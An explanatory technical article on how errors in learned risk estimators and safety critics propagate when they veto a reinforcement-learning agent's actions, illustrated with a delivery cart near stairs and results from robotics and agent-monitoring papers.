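# How errors in learned risk estimators propagate when they veto an agent's actions

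## How a learned risk estimate blocks an action

A learned risk estimator is a function, fitted to data, that scores how likely a proposed action is to lead to failure. Engineers place it between the program that chooses actions and the equipment that carries them out. If an action's score is too high, a rule called a veto, or filter, stops or changes the action before it takes effect. Researchers have built such vetoes for walking robots, insulin dosing in simulated patients, and language-model programs that operate other software.

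Learning a risk estimate is attractive because failure is often easy to recognise but hard to describe in advance. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot falling over, which is easy to see even though the conditions that lead to it are hard to list in full. But a learned estimator will sometimes pass a dangerous action (a miss) or stop a safe one (a false block). Either mistake also affects later steps, because the action that runs now determines which states come next and, often, which data the estimator learns from.

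### The decision problem and its constraint

This section uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward. An agent acts on an environment in discrete steps. At each step, it observes a state s and chooses an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s' with a probability that depends on s and a. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Each step has a reward, which measures progress on the task, and a cost, which measures harm. An episode is one run from a starting state to the goal, a time limit or a failure.

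The running example is a delivery cart on a landing beside a flight of stairs. Its state is its distance from the stair edge and its current speed. Once a second, the agent proposes a speed and a direction. The agent earns reward for reaching a door on the far side and fails if a wheel goes over the edge. The veto stops any proposal whose estimated risk is above the threshold, ε = 0.10.

The usual way to write safety into such a problem is the constrained Markov decision process, where the goal is to maximise expected total reward while keeping expected total cost at or below a limit d. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute its popularity to cost having the same mathematical structure as reward, which lets existing algorithms carry over. But the limit applies to an average. If a fall has a cost of 1 and d is 0.1, a cart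 that drives over the edge in one episode out of ten and incurs no cost in the other nine meets the limit exactly. A veto instead tests each step. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, rejected constraints in expectation because they wanted temperatures in a data centre, or torques in a robot, to stay within bounds in every state the system visits.

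Average cost can also differ from the probability of failure. The probability of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps, so a cap on the expected number also caps the probability, but not vice versa. For example, an agent that spends fifty steps in unsafe states in one episode out of a hundred has a failure probability of 0.01 and an expected count of 0.5. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a cost that is slightly negative on safe steps, so that an episode's total equals the number of unsafe steps minus a chosen δ. Keeping the average total at or below zero keeps the failure probability at or below δ (exactly so when future costs are not discounted), but this condition is sufficient, not necessary.

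The expected number of failures equals the probability of failure if the episode ends at the first failure, because the count is then either 0 or 1. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011; first published in a journal in 2005) bases its definition of risk on ending episodes this way. This let them learn the probability of failure with the same methods that learn expected reward, and later safety critics kept the approach.

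### What a safety critic computes

A safety critic is a risk estimator that reinforcement learning trains to predict future failure from a state and an action. Let I(s) equal 1 if s is a failure and 0 otherwise, and let Q(s,a) be the probability that the episode ends in failure once the agent takes action a in state s. If s is already a failure, Q is 1. If not, failure can only come later, so Q equals the average of the same probability one step on, over the possible next states s' and next actions a'. One line covers both cases:

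Q(s,a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) E[Q(s',a')]

Designers usually multiply the second term by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

Q(s,a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ E[Q(s',a')]

For each recorded step, training computes the right-hand side and nudges the network's output for (s,a) towards it. The right-hand side includes the network's own prediction for the next step, often from a slightly older copy of the network. This is called bootstrapping, and it can make an error at one state part of the training target for the state before it.

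With γ below 1, a failure k steps ahead is weighted by γᵏ, so the discounted estimate never exceeds the true risk, as Geibel and Wysotzki note, and can be far below it. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) used discounts between 0.5 and 0.85 with thresholds between 0.05 and 0.35. One of their navigation tasks had γ = 0.65 and ε = 0.2. At those settings, an action that made a crash certain four steps later would score 0.65⁴, or about 0.18, and pass because its score is below the threshold. They discounted heavily because at high γ the large values spread over so much of the state space that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart. A threshold on this scale is a tuning parameter and should not be read as a failure probability.

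Other estimators differ in how far ahead they predict. A cost model predicts the immediate cost of a step, while a cost critic predicts the cost accumulated from that step on. In *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a predictor of violations within a short horizon. How far ahead an estimator must predict depends on how long the system takes to get back to safety. A car travelling towards a kerb one metre away at 80 km/h has not yet failed, but braking can no longer prevent failure, so a veto that acts only at the last step before failure comes too late. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) call such states irrecoverable in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*.

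### Whose future the critic predicts

The recursion leaves open who chooses the next action a'. Suppose the cart is two metres from the edge and the agent proposes one metre per second straight towards it. A second later the cart will be one metre away. From there the agent proposes the same speed again with probability 0.4, which takes the cart over the edge for certain, or turns away with probability 0.6, which fails one time in a hundred. The veto would block the second dash and make an emergency stop instead, but on this polished floor one stop in ten ends in a skid over the edge. Either way, the episode ends there. With γ = 1, the first proposal has these risks:

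| Who acts after the first step | Calculation | Risk | Verdict at ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent without a veto | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.01 | 0.406 | block |
| The agent with the veto | 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.01 | 0.046 | allow |
| The best backup policy (always turn away) | 1 × 0.01 | 0.010 | allow |

All three figures are correct. They describe the same action in the same state and differ only in what follows it.

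Srinivasan and colleagues chose to predict the agent with the veto in force. Their system, SQRL, could have trained its critic on everything the agent had ever done, but those records include early, reckless policies, and a careful action looks dangerous if a reckless one came next. They therefore train the critic on fresh episodes from the filtered agent. Thananjeyan and colleagues do much the same. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, predict the best backup policy instead, and they predict the worst harm along the way in place of a probability. With h(s) as a measure of harm that is positive in forbidden states, their recursion is

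Q(s,a) = max{ h(s), min over a' of Q(s',a') }

so that an action is acceptable if some continuation keeps the peak at or below zero.

Which version is appropriate depends on the fallback, the policy that runs in place of a blocked action. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) allows any fallback policy, so long as the monitor accurately predicts whether it will keep the system safe. A critic that gives the cart's proposal a risk of 0.010 assumes a clean turn. If the installed fallback is the skidding stop, the real risk is 0.046, more than four times the score, and no amount of extra data will close the gap. Predicting the filtered agent's risk avoids this mismatch but is circular, because the critic's correct values depend on the veto, which depends on the critic. Those values shift whenever someone changes ε or the fallback.

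### One decision, step by step

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives control engineers the standard description of a safety filter, which has a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention scheme that decides between the agent's action and the fallback. The cart's veto has all three. At two metres, the agent proposes a speed of one metre per second. The estimator, trained on the filtered agent, returns 0.05, which is below the threshold of 0.10, so the cart moves. At one metre, the agent proposes the same speed, but the estimator returns 0.93 and the emergency stop runs instead.

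The system then stores the outcome with either the action the agent proposed or the action that ran. In Recovery RL, the critic learns from the action that ran, while the agent's policy learns from the same outcome with its own proposal recorded as the action. Otherwise the policy would never connect the proposal with its consequence and might keep proposing the same action.

Some designs estimate risk before the controller chooses an action. Liu and colleagues score every available action, discard those above the threshold, and let the controller pick the most valuable of the rest. This is practical for a short list of insulin doses, but less so for a robot with 29 joints. In either order, the filter usually just accepts or rejects an action. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) finds that most existing filters use this binary logic, either replacing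 the action outright or projecting it onto a permitted set.

### What runs in place of a blocked action

The least intrusive fallback is to choose another action from the agent's own policy. SQRL samples several actions from the policy, removes those that the critic scores above ε, and picks among the rest in proportion to their probability under the policy. This needs no second controller, but it works only if the policy sometimes proposes a safe action. A cart agent whose policy has concentrated on dashing to the door may sample only variations of that dash.

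Projection changes the action by the smallest amount that satisfies the constraint. Dalal and colleagues made it cheap with a linear cost model. A network reads the state and outputs a vector g, and the predicted value of a safety signal after action a is its current value c plus g·a. If that signal must stay below a limit C, the corrected action has a closed form:

a* = a − λg, where λ = max{0, (g·a + c − C) / (g·g)}

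For the cart, suppose the signal is minus the distance to the edge, and the limit requires at least 0.4 metres after the next step. The cart is one metre away and proposes 1.0 m/s. The true g is 1, so λ is 0.4 and the cart moves at 0.6 m/s, ending the step exactly at the limit. If the network instead outputs 0.8 for g, the formula permits 0.75 m/s, and the cart ends 0.25 metres from the edge. Because projection changes the action as little as possible, it puts the corrected action on the estimated boundary, so any error in the unsafe direction takes the cart past the true limit. Adding a margin to the limit helps, and Dalal and colleagues left some slack for inertia.

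FAITH replaces the formula with a network that adds a correction to the proposed action. Training penalises the size of the correction and, much more heavily, any predicted harm above −δ, where δ is the margin. The critic can then be nonlinear, and the robot needs no search at each step, but the correction is itself a learned approximation.

A recovery policy takes full control from the agent. In Recovery RL it is a second agent, trained to lower the critic's score, either directly or by planning with a learned model of the dynamics. Sue and colleagues replace the proposed action with the one that has the best safety value. Since the same critic is used to trigger the takeover and to choose the recovery actions, errors in one region of the critic can affect both. Wang and colleagues note that when the agent keeps pushing towards the boundary, control switches back and forth between the agent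 and the recovery policy and the motion becomes erratic, whereas correcting to the nearest allowed action is smoother.

Doing nothing is also a fallback, but whether it is safe depends on the state. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) gives the example of a drone on the ground at zero velocity, which stays safe under zero input. The same input can be unsafe in mid-air, and the paper warns that a naively executed fallback can create new hazards. For automated driving, *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines fail-safe supervision as reaching a minimal-risk condition in finite time while respecting the safety constraints on the way there, so a car that merely stops sending commands does not qualify.

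### When no action passes

Sometimes every action scores above the threshold. For example, when the cart is half a metre from the edge at full speed, the estimated risks might be 0.30 for a sharp turn, 0.35 for a stop and 1.00 for carrying on. SQRL and the controller of Liu and colleagues both choose the action with the lowest estimated risk, here the sharp turn. FAITH makes nearly the same choice without a separate rule. When no action is acceptable, the harm term dominates its training objective, and an ideal filter chooses actions whose predicted harm is within a fixed bound of the minimum. This bound shrinks as the penalty weight grows. Dalal and colleagues assume that at least one action is permitted, and strict projection has no solution if none is.

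The estimator must then rank bad options, whereas in ordinary operation it must place actions on the correct side of 0.10. An estimator can be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other. The threshold also no longer limits anything, since the system executes an action that it scored at 0.30.

### From weighted objectives to learned filters

Geibel and Wysotzki weighted value against risk in a single objective, with no separate veto, and raised the weight on value step by step until the risk in some state passed a limit chosen by the user. Their main application was a feed tank upstream of a distillation column, where level and concentrations had to stay within bounds. In 2018, Dalal and colleagues instead checked safety at the moment of execution, using a model that predicted one step ahead and was trained on random actions. SQRL, from 2020, added a safety critic that estimates risk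 further ahead. Its agent first trains where failure is tolerable and then uses the critic in a riskier task, although the predicted risk also remains in the agent's own objective. Recovery RL, from the same year, removed the predicted risk from that objective and left safety to a second policy.

FAITH, from 2026, keeps that separation. Its agent maximises only reward, but it trains with the filter active and so adapts to the corrections. In their tutorial, Wang and colleagues explain that classical computation can produce a safety function without learning for systems with few state variables and known equations. They recommend reinforcement learning mainly for systems accessible only as a black box.

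### Where an error can enter

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the filtered agent's discounted failure probability stays within ε. The proof assumes that the critic returns the true value, that its training data cover the states and actions the agent meets later, and that every safe state has a safe action. It also assumes that any step able to cause a failure does so with probability above ε. The researchers did not impose these conditions in their experiments, and a working system can violate them in several ways.

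Errors can start in the labels, because something has to detect a failure before I(s) can record it. On their physical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise collisions, so the critic learned from another model's output. In simulation, they counted an object as toppled once it had tilted by 15 degrees. The state representation may also omit relevant information. If the cart records distance and speed but not whether the floor is wet, wet and dry landings receive the same score. Liu and colleagues compress recent history into a short summary and bound the resulting error in the value of actions. With a discount of 0.9, their bound multiplies the information lost in the summary by 100 and the error in the risk predictor by 10.

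Training adds errors through discounting, bootstrapping and the choice of which policy's future to predict. Recovery RL trains two critics and uses the higher risk estimate, a mild form of the deliberate pessimism in conservative safety critics. The training data may also contain few failures, or only certain kinds. For one object-handling task, Thananjeyan and colleagues supplied 20,000 steps recorded from a scripted controller with added noise, and only 363 of them contained a violation.

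These faults also affect the threshold. In the scheme of Sue and colleagues, a threshold of zero separates safe states from irrecoverable ones if the values are exact. For learned values, they advise starting at zero and raising the threshold until the filter is cautious enough. The fallback can fail even when the estimate is right. To distinguish these failures from errors in the estimate, Thananjeyan and colleagues checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when each violation occurred. If it was, they attributed the violation to the recovery policy, and if not, to the critic. This method is imperfect because it attributes violations caused by the critic's late warnings to the recovery policy.

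## From estimation error to missed dangers and false blocks

A veto either blocks an action or allows it, so an error in the risk score does harm only when it changes that decision. How often this happens depends on the threshold, how many of the agent's proposals are dangerous, and how close to the limit the agent works. A proposal counts as dangerous here if executing it would lead to failure, and as safe otherwise. By this definition, even an estimator with exact probabilities misses some dangers, because at a threshold of ε = 0.10 it allows every action it scores at 0.05, and one in twenty of those will fail.

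### Calibration, ranking and error rates

Calibration compares scores with outcomes. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) defines a forecast as perfectly calibrated if, among all cases with the same score, the event happens exactly as often as the score indicates. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between score and observed frequency.

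Ranking quality depends only on the order of the scores. Its usual measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous proposal scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The operating point is the pair of error rates, β and α, that one particular threshold produces. Good calibration or good ranking does not ensure a good operating point. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposals are dangerous and ε = 0.10. Three invented estimators then perform as follows:

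| Scores | Calibration error | AUROC | Miss rate β | False-block rate α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 for every proposal | 0 | 0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.09 if dangerous, 0.01 if safe | 0.028 | 1.0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.11 if dangerous, 0.09 if safe | 0.106 | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

The constant score of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated, because 2% of the proposals are dangerous, but it doesn't distinguish dangerous proposals from safe ones. Scores of 0.09 for dangerous proposals and 0.01 for safe ones separate the two groups completely, but they let every danger through because both are below ε. Lowering ε to 0.05 would fix this without retraining. The estimator with the worst calibration error makes no mistakes, but a shift of 0.02 in its scores would make it fail.

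Rossellini and colleagues give a sharper example. If an event happens in 75% of cases, a constant forecast of 0.75 is perfectly calibrated. But lowering the forecast by a tiny amount wherever the event will happen, and raising it by the same amount wherever it will not, makes a decision rule with its threshold at 0.75 wrong in every case.

In trained networks, too, calibration can change substantially while ranking barely changes. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, trained a collision predictor for simulated manipulation tasks with and without a loss term that penalises miscalibration. With the term, the AUROC was 0.88 and the calibration error was 0.04. Without it, they were 0.87 and 0.14. The paper also lists miss rates of 14% and 16%, at a threshold meant to catch 90% of collisions, but those figures are doubtful because the same column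 lists a miss rate of 88% for a random scorer, which should miss about 10% at such a threshold. This problem does not affect the comparison of AUROC and calibration error, since neither depends on a threshold.

### Which errors change a decision

A threshold of 0.10 makes sense if a missed danger costs nine times as much as a false block. At a risk of exactly 0.10, allowing the action then has an expected cost of 0.1 × 9 and blocking it has an expected cost of 0.9 × 1, which are equal. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, work out what a miscalibrated score costs in such a setting. If the score and the observed frequency behind it lie on the same side of the threshold, the cost is zero. If they lie on opposite sides, the cost is proportional to the distance between the observed frequency and the threshold. Measured in false blocks, the loss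 here is

10 × |observed frequency − 0.10|

When the cart's estimator gives a score of 0.08 to actions that fail 2% of the time, it overstates the risk fourfold, but this causes no loss because the actions are still correctly allowed. When it gives 0.09 to actions that fail 12% of the time, they are wrongly allowed, and the expected loss per action is equivalent to 0.2 false blocks. If actions with that score fail 60% of the time, the loss is equivalent to 5 false blocks per action.

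Perez-Lebel and colleagues also prove that moving the threshold removes this loss just as well as recalibrating the scores does, provided that observed frequency never falls as the score rises. Both remedies need held-out data to estimate how frequency varies with the score, and neither helps when one score covers actions with very different risks, such as the same manoeuvre on wet and dry floors.

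An average over all scores is therefore a poor way to judge a veto. Rossellini and colleagues add that in many practical cases, no method can reliably estimate the expected calibration error from finite data. They propose checking intervals of scores instead, such as all scores above a cutoff, and recording the largest total gap in any interval. If that gap is δ, no recalibration that preserves the order of the scores can lower the expected decision loss by more than 2δ. But the gap weights each interval by how often scores fall in it. If only one proposal in fifty scores above ε, a total gap of 0.01 is compatible with an average error of 0.5 among the actions the veto blocks.

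The exact position of ε matters more when more proposals score near it. *SEVI* (2026), a system for reinforcement learning on physical robots, has one threshold for risk and another for the model's uncertainty, both chosen using 50 successful and 50 failed rollouts. Shifting both by 20% changed the final success rate by less than 5% on inserting a USB plug and less than 9% on moving a nut. These results are reassuring about task performance, but success rates don't measure how many more dangerous actions the veto allowed.

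*NEXUS* (2026), which screens the plans of language-model agents that use software tools, contains an even clearer case of insensitivity. Recalibration cut its risk scorer's calibration error about 6.5 times. Yet two very different pairs of thresholds, 0.30 and 0.10 against 0.75 and 0.70, gave the same F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms. Either few plans scored between the two pairs, or the system's other checks decided those cases, since the scorer has only a supporting role. The test set of about 64 synthetic examples was too small to tell which.

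### A thousand proposals

Take a veto with β = 5% and α = 10%, and again 1,000 proposals of which 20 are dangerous. The veto stops 19 of the dangerous ones and lets one through. It also stops 98 of the 980 safe ones. Only 19 of its 117 blocks are right, or 16%. In general, the share of blocks that are right is

q(1 − β) / [q(1 − β) + (1 − q)α]

and it falls with q. If the agent becomes more careful and only 2 proposals in 1,000 are dangerous, the same veto is right in about 2% of its blocks, though nothing about the estimator has changed. To be right half the time at q = 2%, it would need a false-block rate of about 1.9%.

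The effect appears in a safety critic that Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, trained on a simulated four-legged robot. They used the critic to choose training conditions, not to block actions, and tested how well it ranked the states the robot visited. The highest-scoring tenth of states had 6.9 times the overall rate of collisions within the next two seconds, so it held about 69% of all the states that preceded a collision. Despite this strong ranking, a veto that intervened only in that tenth would have missed the other roughly 31%.

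Precision was much weaker. Averaged over all thresholds, the share of collision alarms that were correct was only about 8 percentage points higher than with random alarms. Leg contacts with the ground or obstacles were just 2.8 times as frequent in the riskiest tenth as overall, but precision for them exceeded chance by 46 points. The critic concentrated collisions in the riskiest tenth more than it did contacts, yet a larger share of its collision alarms were false, as expected when collisions are much rarer.

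### From one step to an episode

A miss rate of 5% sounds low until the steps accumulate. If the steps are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous action runs during an episode of H steps is

1 − (1 − qβ)^H

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) derives this formula for vetoes on the tool calls of language-model agents, but it applies to any veto that meets its conditions. With q = 2%, β = 5% and H = 200, the veto lowers the chance of failure in an episode from 98% to 18%. It also makes about 20 false blocks in a full-length episode.

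Reducing the chance to 1% requires a miss rate near 0.25%, twenty times lower. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 1,200 dangerous proposals without a single miss, which at q = 2% means collecting about 60,000 proposals. Even with no misses, the 50 failed rollouts in *SEVI*'s calibration set could rule out only miss rates above roughly 6%, if each rollout counts as one independent case.

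Real errors are rarely independent. If the average rates stay the same but the steps can depend on each other in any way, the chance of at least one executed danger can be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%. Independent errors give 18%, which is close to the maximum. That maximum is the sum of the 200 per-step probabilities of 0.001, a bound that Ray uses because it doesn't require independence. The minimum occurs when all the misses fall in the same 0.1% of episodes.

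Dependence can therefore lower the overall chance of an executed danger while concentrating the failures in a few episodes. Suppose one landing in twenty is wet, the cart's sensors cannot detect this, and the veto misses every danger on wet floors and none on dry ones. On a test set with that mixture of floors, β is still 5%. The chance of an executed danger per episode drops from 18% to about 4.9%, but on a wet landing it is 98%. None of these figures holds if q or β changes, as both can when the agent's policy shifts or when the agent proposes something new after a block.

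Dependence matters in the same way for a second estimator. Suppose two estimators each have β = 5% and α = 10%, and either can block an action. If their misses are independent, the combined miss rate is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, which is what the 1% target requires. If they miss the same dangers, it remains 5%. The combined false-block rate lies between 10% and 20%. Ray gives these limits for any number of estimators, using the Fréchet–Hoeffding inequalities. Two networks trained on the same records are likely to miss some of the same dangers, so multiplying their miss rates probably understates the combined rate unless measurements show that they fail independently.

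### The best trade-off from fixed information

For a single decision, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, limits how close a better rule could come to a miss rate of 0.25% with the information the veto already has. Ray applies the lemma to vetoes. Given what the veto observes and the highest miss rate it may have, the way to minimize false blocks is to block observations in order of their likelihood ratio, from highest to lowest. This ratio is how much more common an observation is among dangerous proposals than among safe ones. The order starts with the observations where blocking stops the fewest safe actions for each dangerous action caught.

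For illustration, suppose the cart's veto sees only the proposed speed:

| Proposed speed | Share of dangerous proposals | Share of safe proposals | Likelihood ratio | Risk at q = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 70% | 2% | 35 | 0.42 |
| Medium | 25% | 8% | 3.1 | 0.06 |
| Slow | 5% | 90% | 0.06 | 0.001 |

Blocking only fast proposals gives β = 30% and α = 2%. Blocking medium ones as well gives β = 5% and α = 10%, the rates in the worked case. To reach β = 0.25%, the veto must also block 95% of slow proposals at random, because speed does not distinguish the dangerous slow proposals from the safe ones. The false-block rate α then rises to 95.5%, and the cart barely moves. No retraining, ensemble or wrapper can do better if speed is the only input.

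An estimator that reports exactly the risks in the last column is perfectly calibrated, but at ε = 0.10 it blocks only the fast proposals and misses 30% of the dangers. Reaching β = 5% requires a threshold below 0.06. Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores changes only the threshold at which each pair of α and β occurs, not which pairs are available.

If the veto uses it well, more information can improve the trade-off and never worsens it. A distance sensor would help the cart if it separated dangerous slow proposals from harmless slow ones, but it would not help at β = 0.25% if it only sorted the fast proposals more finely.

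For the same reason, a designer cannot tell from an AUROC whether an estimator is good enough. Ray had 23 language models score 132 short instructions, 35 of them malicious, and found AUROCs from 0.66 to 0.86. Gemma-2-9B had an AUROC of 0.81, but at a setting where it missed about 1% of the malicious instructions, it blocked 78% of the harmless ones. A usable specification would name the operating point, for example at most 10% false blocks at a miss rate of 5%. The lemma also covers only a fixed stream of proposals. Once a block changes what the agent proposes next, the best rule has to account for those later proposals.

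### How discounting distorts a probability

The threshold calculation treats the score as a probability, but a discounted critic's score is not one. Even with a mild discount of γ = 0.99, a certain failure 100 steps away scores only about 0.37. On a robot that acts 50 times a second, like the one Ovinnikov and colleagues simulated, that failure is two seconds away. At 230 steps, the score is just below 0.10, so a veto threshold of 0.10 would let the action through.

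Discounting can also rank two actions in the wrong order of risk. An action that fails on the next step with probability 0.4 scores about 0.40, so it ranks as riskier than one that is certain to fail in 100 steps, which scores about 0.37. Recalibration cannot fix this, because a score of 0.37 may also stand for a 37% chance of immediate failure, and no single corrected value is right for both cases. Because the discount applies per step, doubling the control frequency also lowers the score of the same physical danger unless the designer adjusts γ.

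Srinivasan and colleagues tune ε and γ together for each task, before the agent starts on the riskier version. Their navigation task has a short route between two lava pits and a longer way around. Over several trials, the agent consistently took the longer route with ε = 0.05 and the short route with ε = 0.2. The threshold changed how cautious the agent was, but this comparison does not show that the short route failed at most 20% of the time.

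### Why the same error rate harms some tasks more

A cart in the middle of the landing can tolerate a large error in its predicted position, while a cart driving along the stair edge cannot. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, turn this observation into an exact condition and measure it in simulation. Their filter predicts the next state with a learned, nearly linear model. A barrier h measures the room left before a limit, and the filter asks that h not shrink too fast:

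h(next) ≥ (1 − η) h(now)

where η is the largest share of the remaining room that one step may use up. Because the model is imperfect, the filter adds a margin ρ to the requirement. The surplus s is the amount by which the executed action beats even this stricter requirement, according to the model. Their Proposition 2 states that the original condition holds exactly when the model overestimates the next h by no more than ρ + s.

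Suppose the cart's distance from the edge, h, is now 1 metre, with η = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1 metres. The next distance must be at least 0.5 metres, and the filter requires a predicted distance of at least 0.6. If the agent proposes an action with a predicted distance of 0.9 metres, the surplus is 0.3 metres, and the model can overestimate the distance by up to 0.4 metres before the condition fails. If the filter has corrected the proposal to the minimum of 0.6 metres, the surplus is zero and the model can overestimate by only 0.1 metres.

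Kushwaha and Biron count a step as near the limit when its surplus is smaller than the margin. On their trained agents, they measured how many steps were near the limit, how often the model's error stayed within the margin on those steps, and how often the condition failed:

| Task | Steps near the limit | Coverage on those steps | Steps where the condition failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor in 3D, hovering | 0.2% | 0.92 | 0.07% |
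| Quadrotor in 2D, following a path | 2.8% | 0.96 | 0.10% |
| Cart with a pole, following a path | 18.5% | 1.00 | 0.00% |
| Walker (two-legged) | 68.7% | 0.97 | 1.91% |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 99.0% | 0.95 | 4.81% |

Coverage near the limit was about the same on the 2D quadrotor as on the two locomotion tasks, yet the condition failed 19 times as often on Walker and 48 times as often on HalfCheetah. The difference comes from the rewards. Both locomotion tasks reward running forward but impose a speed limit, so the agent earns the most by running right at the limit. Agents trained without a filter or a penalty exceeded it on 88% of Walker steps and 98% of HalfCheetah steps. A quadrotor can hover well without approaching its altitude floor. The cart with a pole operated near its limits on almost a fifth of its steps but had no failures because its model was accurate there, which suggests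 that being near the limit does harm only when the model is also inaccurate.

Failing this condition is a warning sign, but h can shrink too fast and still remain positive. On HalfCheetah, the condition failed on nearly 5% of steps, but the share of steps that broke the speed limit rounded to 0.0%. Even so, in a separate test with the same margin, 28% of HalfCheetah episodes contained at least one breach. On Walker, 2.4% of steps broke the limit, and 80% of episodes contained a breach.

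## Safe and dangerous situations the estimator cannot tell apart

Suppose one of the cart's proposals fails 60% of the time on wet landings and 1% of the time on dry ones, and the cart's sensors cannot tell the two apart. If one landing in twenty is wet, the proposal's score settles at the average failure rate, 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 0.04. At ε = 0.10, the veto allows the proposal on every wet landing, and more training only brings the score closer to 0.04.

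The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem state aliasing. The sensors may not record the difference between the safe and the dangerous situation, the network that compresses their readings may drop it, or the system may fail to use earlier readings that would have revealed it. In each case, the error is irreducible only for a given set of inputs. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates this with two classes that overlap on one measurement but separate completely when a second is added. However, a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data.

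### Information missing from the sensors

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) kept a robot arm's task fixed and varied its sensors. In one task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. Each filter used a world model, a network that compresses sensor readings into a short list of numbers, called a latent, and predicts how each action will change it. The filter lifted the pan in 3 of 20 trials with only a colour camera, and in all 20 when it also had an infrared camera.

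Kim and colleagues also estimated that colour images remove 22% of the uncertainty about the safety label, while infrared images remove 80%. Ordinary accuracy made the colour camera seem much more informative. A simple classifier was right on 87% of colour images, but its average accuracy over the safe and unsafe classes was only 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A third filter had only colour images at run time, but its world model was trained to predict infrared images. It too lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though earlier than necessary and at more variable temperatures. The extra training seems to have taught the fallback to prevent overheating by lifting the pan, without giving the filter a reliable sign of when to act.

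In the other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A colour camera shows a spill only once it happens, but a touch sensor on the finger can help distinguish a full bottle from an empty one beforehand. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model put the chance of a spill below 0.2 for more than half of the action sequences that then caused one, whereas the model with touch made this error once.

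Kim and colleagues then used recorded spills to set each filter's threshold, aiming to let through about 12% of the pours that would spill. The thresholds were 0.02 for the colour-only filter and 0.24 for the one with touch. In new trials, both filters let through 14% of pours from full bottles, but the colour-only filter blocked 82% of the harmless pours from empty bottles, compared with 40% for the filter with touch. Calibration had removed the colour-only filter's excess misses, but its lack of touch information now caused extra false blocks.

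In a simulated version of the hotplate task, a vehicle started on a hot patch of ground and had to leave before it overheated, but the colour camera showed burn damage only after the vehicle had left the patch. The filter trained on colour images learned to stay on the patch, where no damage was visible, and the vehicle overheated. With infrared images, the filter drove the vehicle off in time.

### Information the encoder discards

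Sensors can also record a danger that never reaches the estimator, because the encoder, the part of the world model that turns readings into a latent, may leave it out. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) separates this case from dangers the sensors miss. If two states have the same latent, every filter that reads only the latent and the proposed action must treat them alike. Two states that produce the same sensor readings also have the same latent. A second encoder can therefore recover what the first one left out, but only if the sensors recorded it.

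Training often gives an encoder no reason to keep safety information. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) studies encoders trained to make the next latent predictable, with a penalty that stops the latent from collapsing to a constant. The paper proves that, for some linear systems, training can reach its optimum while the encoder discards every unstable direction, where a small disturbance grows unless the controller corrects it. In these systems, the state splits into an unstable part and a stable part, and the stable part's next value depends only on its current value and the action. If the encoder keeps only the stable part, the next latent can be predicted perfectly from the current latent and the action, and the latent still varies enough to satisfy the penalty.

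Toso and colleagues add a training term that reconstructs the actions from the first and last latents of a sequence. In the linear case, exact reconstruction forces the encoder to keep every direction that the actions can influence within that sequence. This guarantee does not cover an obstacle that the robot cannot move.

Prediction error does not reveal what the encoder leaves out either. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, simulated a cart balancing a pole, with an encoder that kept the pole's angle and angular speed but not the cart's position. Two runs started with the pole at the same angle. In one, the cart was at rest in the middle of the track, and in the other it was 1.5 metres from the middle and moving outwards. The latents, control inputs and prediction errors were identical in both runs, yet one cart left the track after 9.0 seconds and the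 other after 1.8. No monitor that reads only latents and control inputs could have distinguished the runs, even with the full history of each run. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that becomes more cautious when the predicted and observed latents disagree, but that disagreement was the same in both of these runs.

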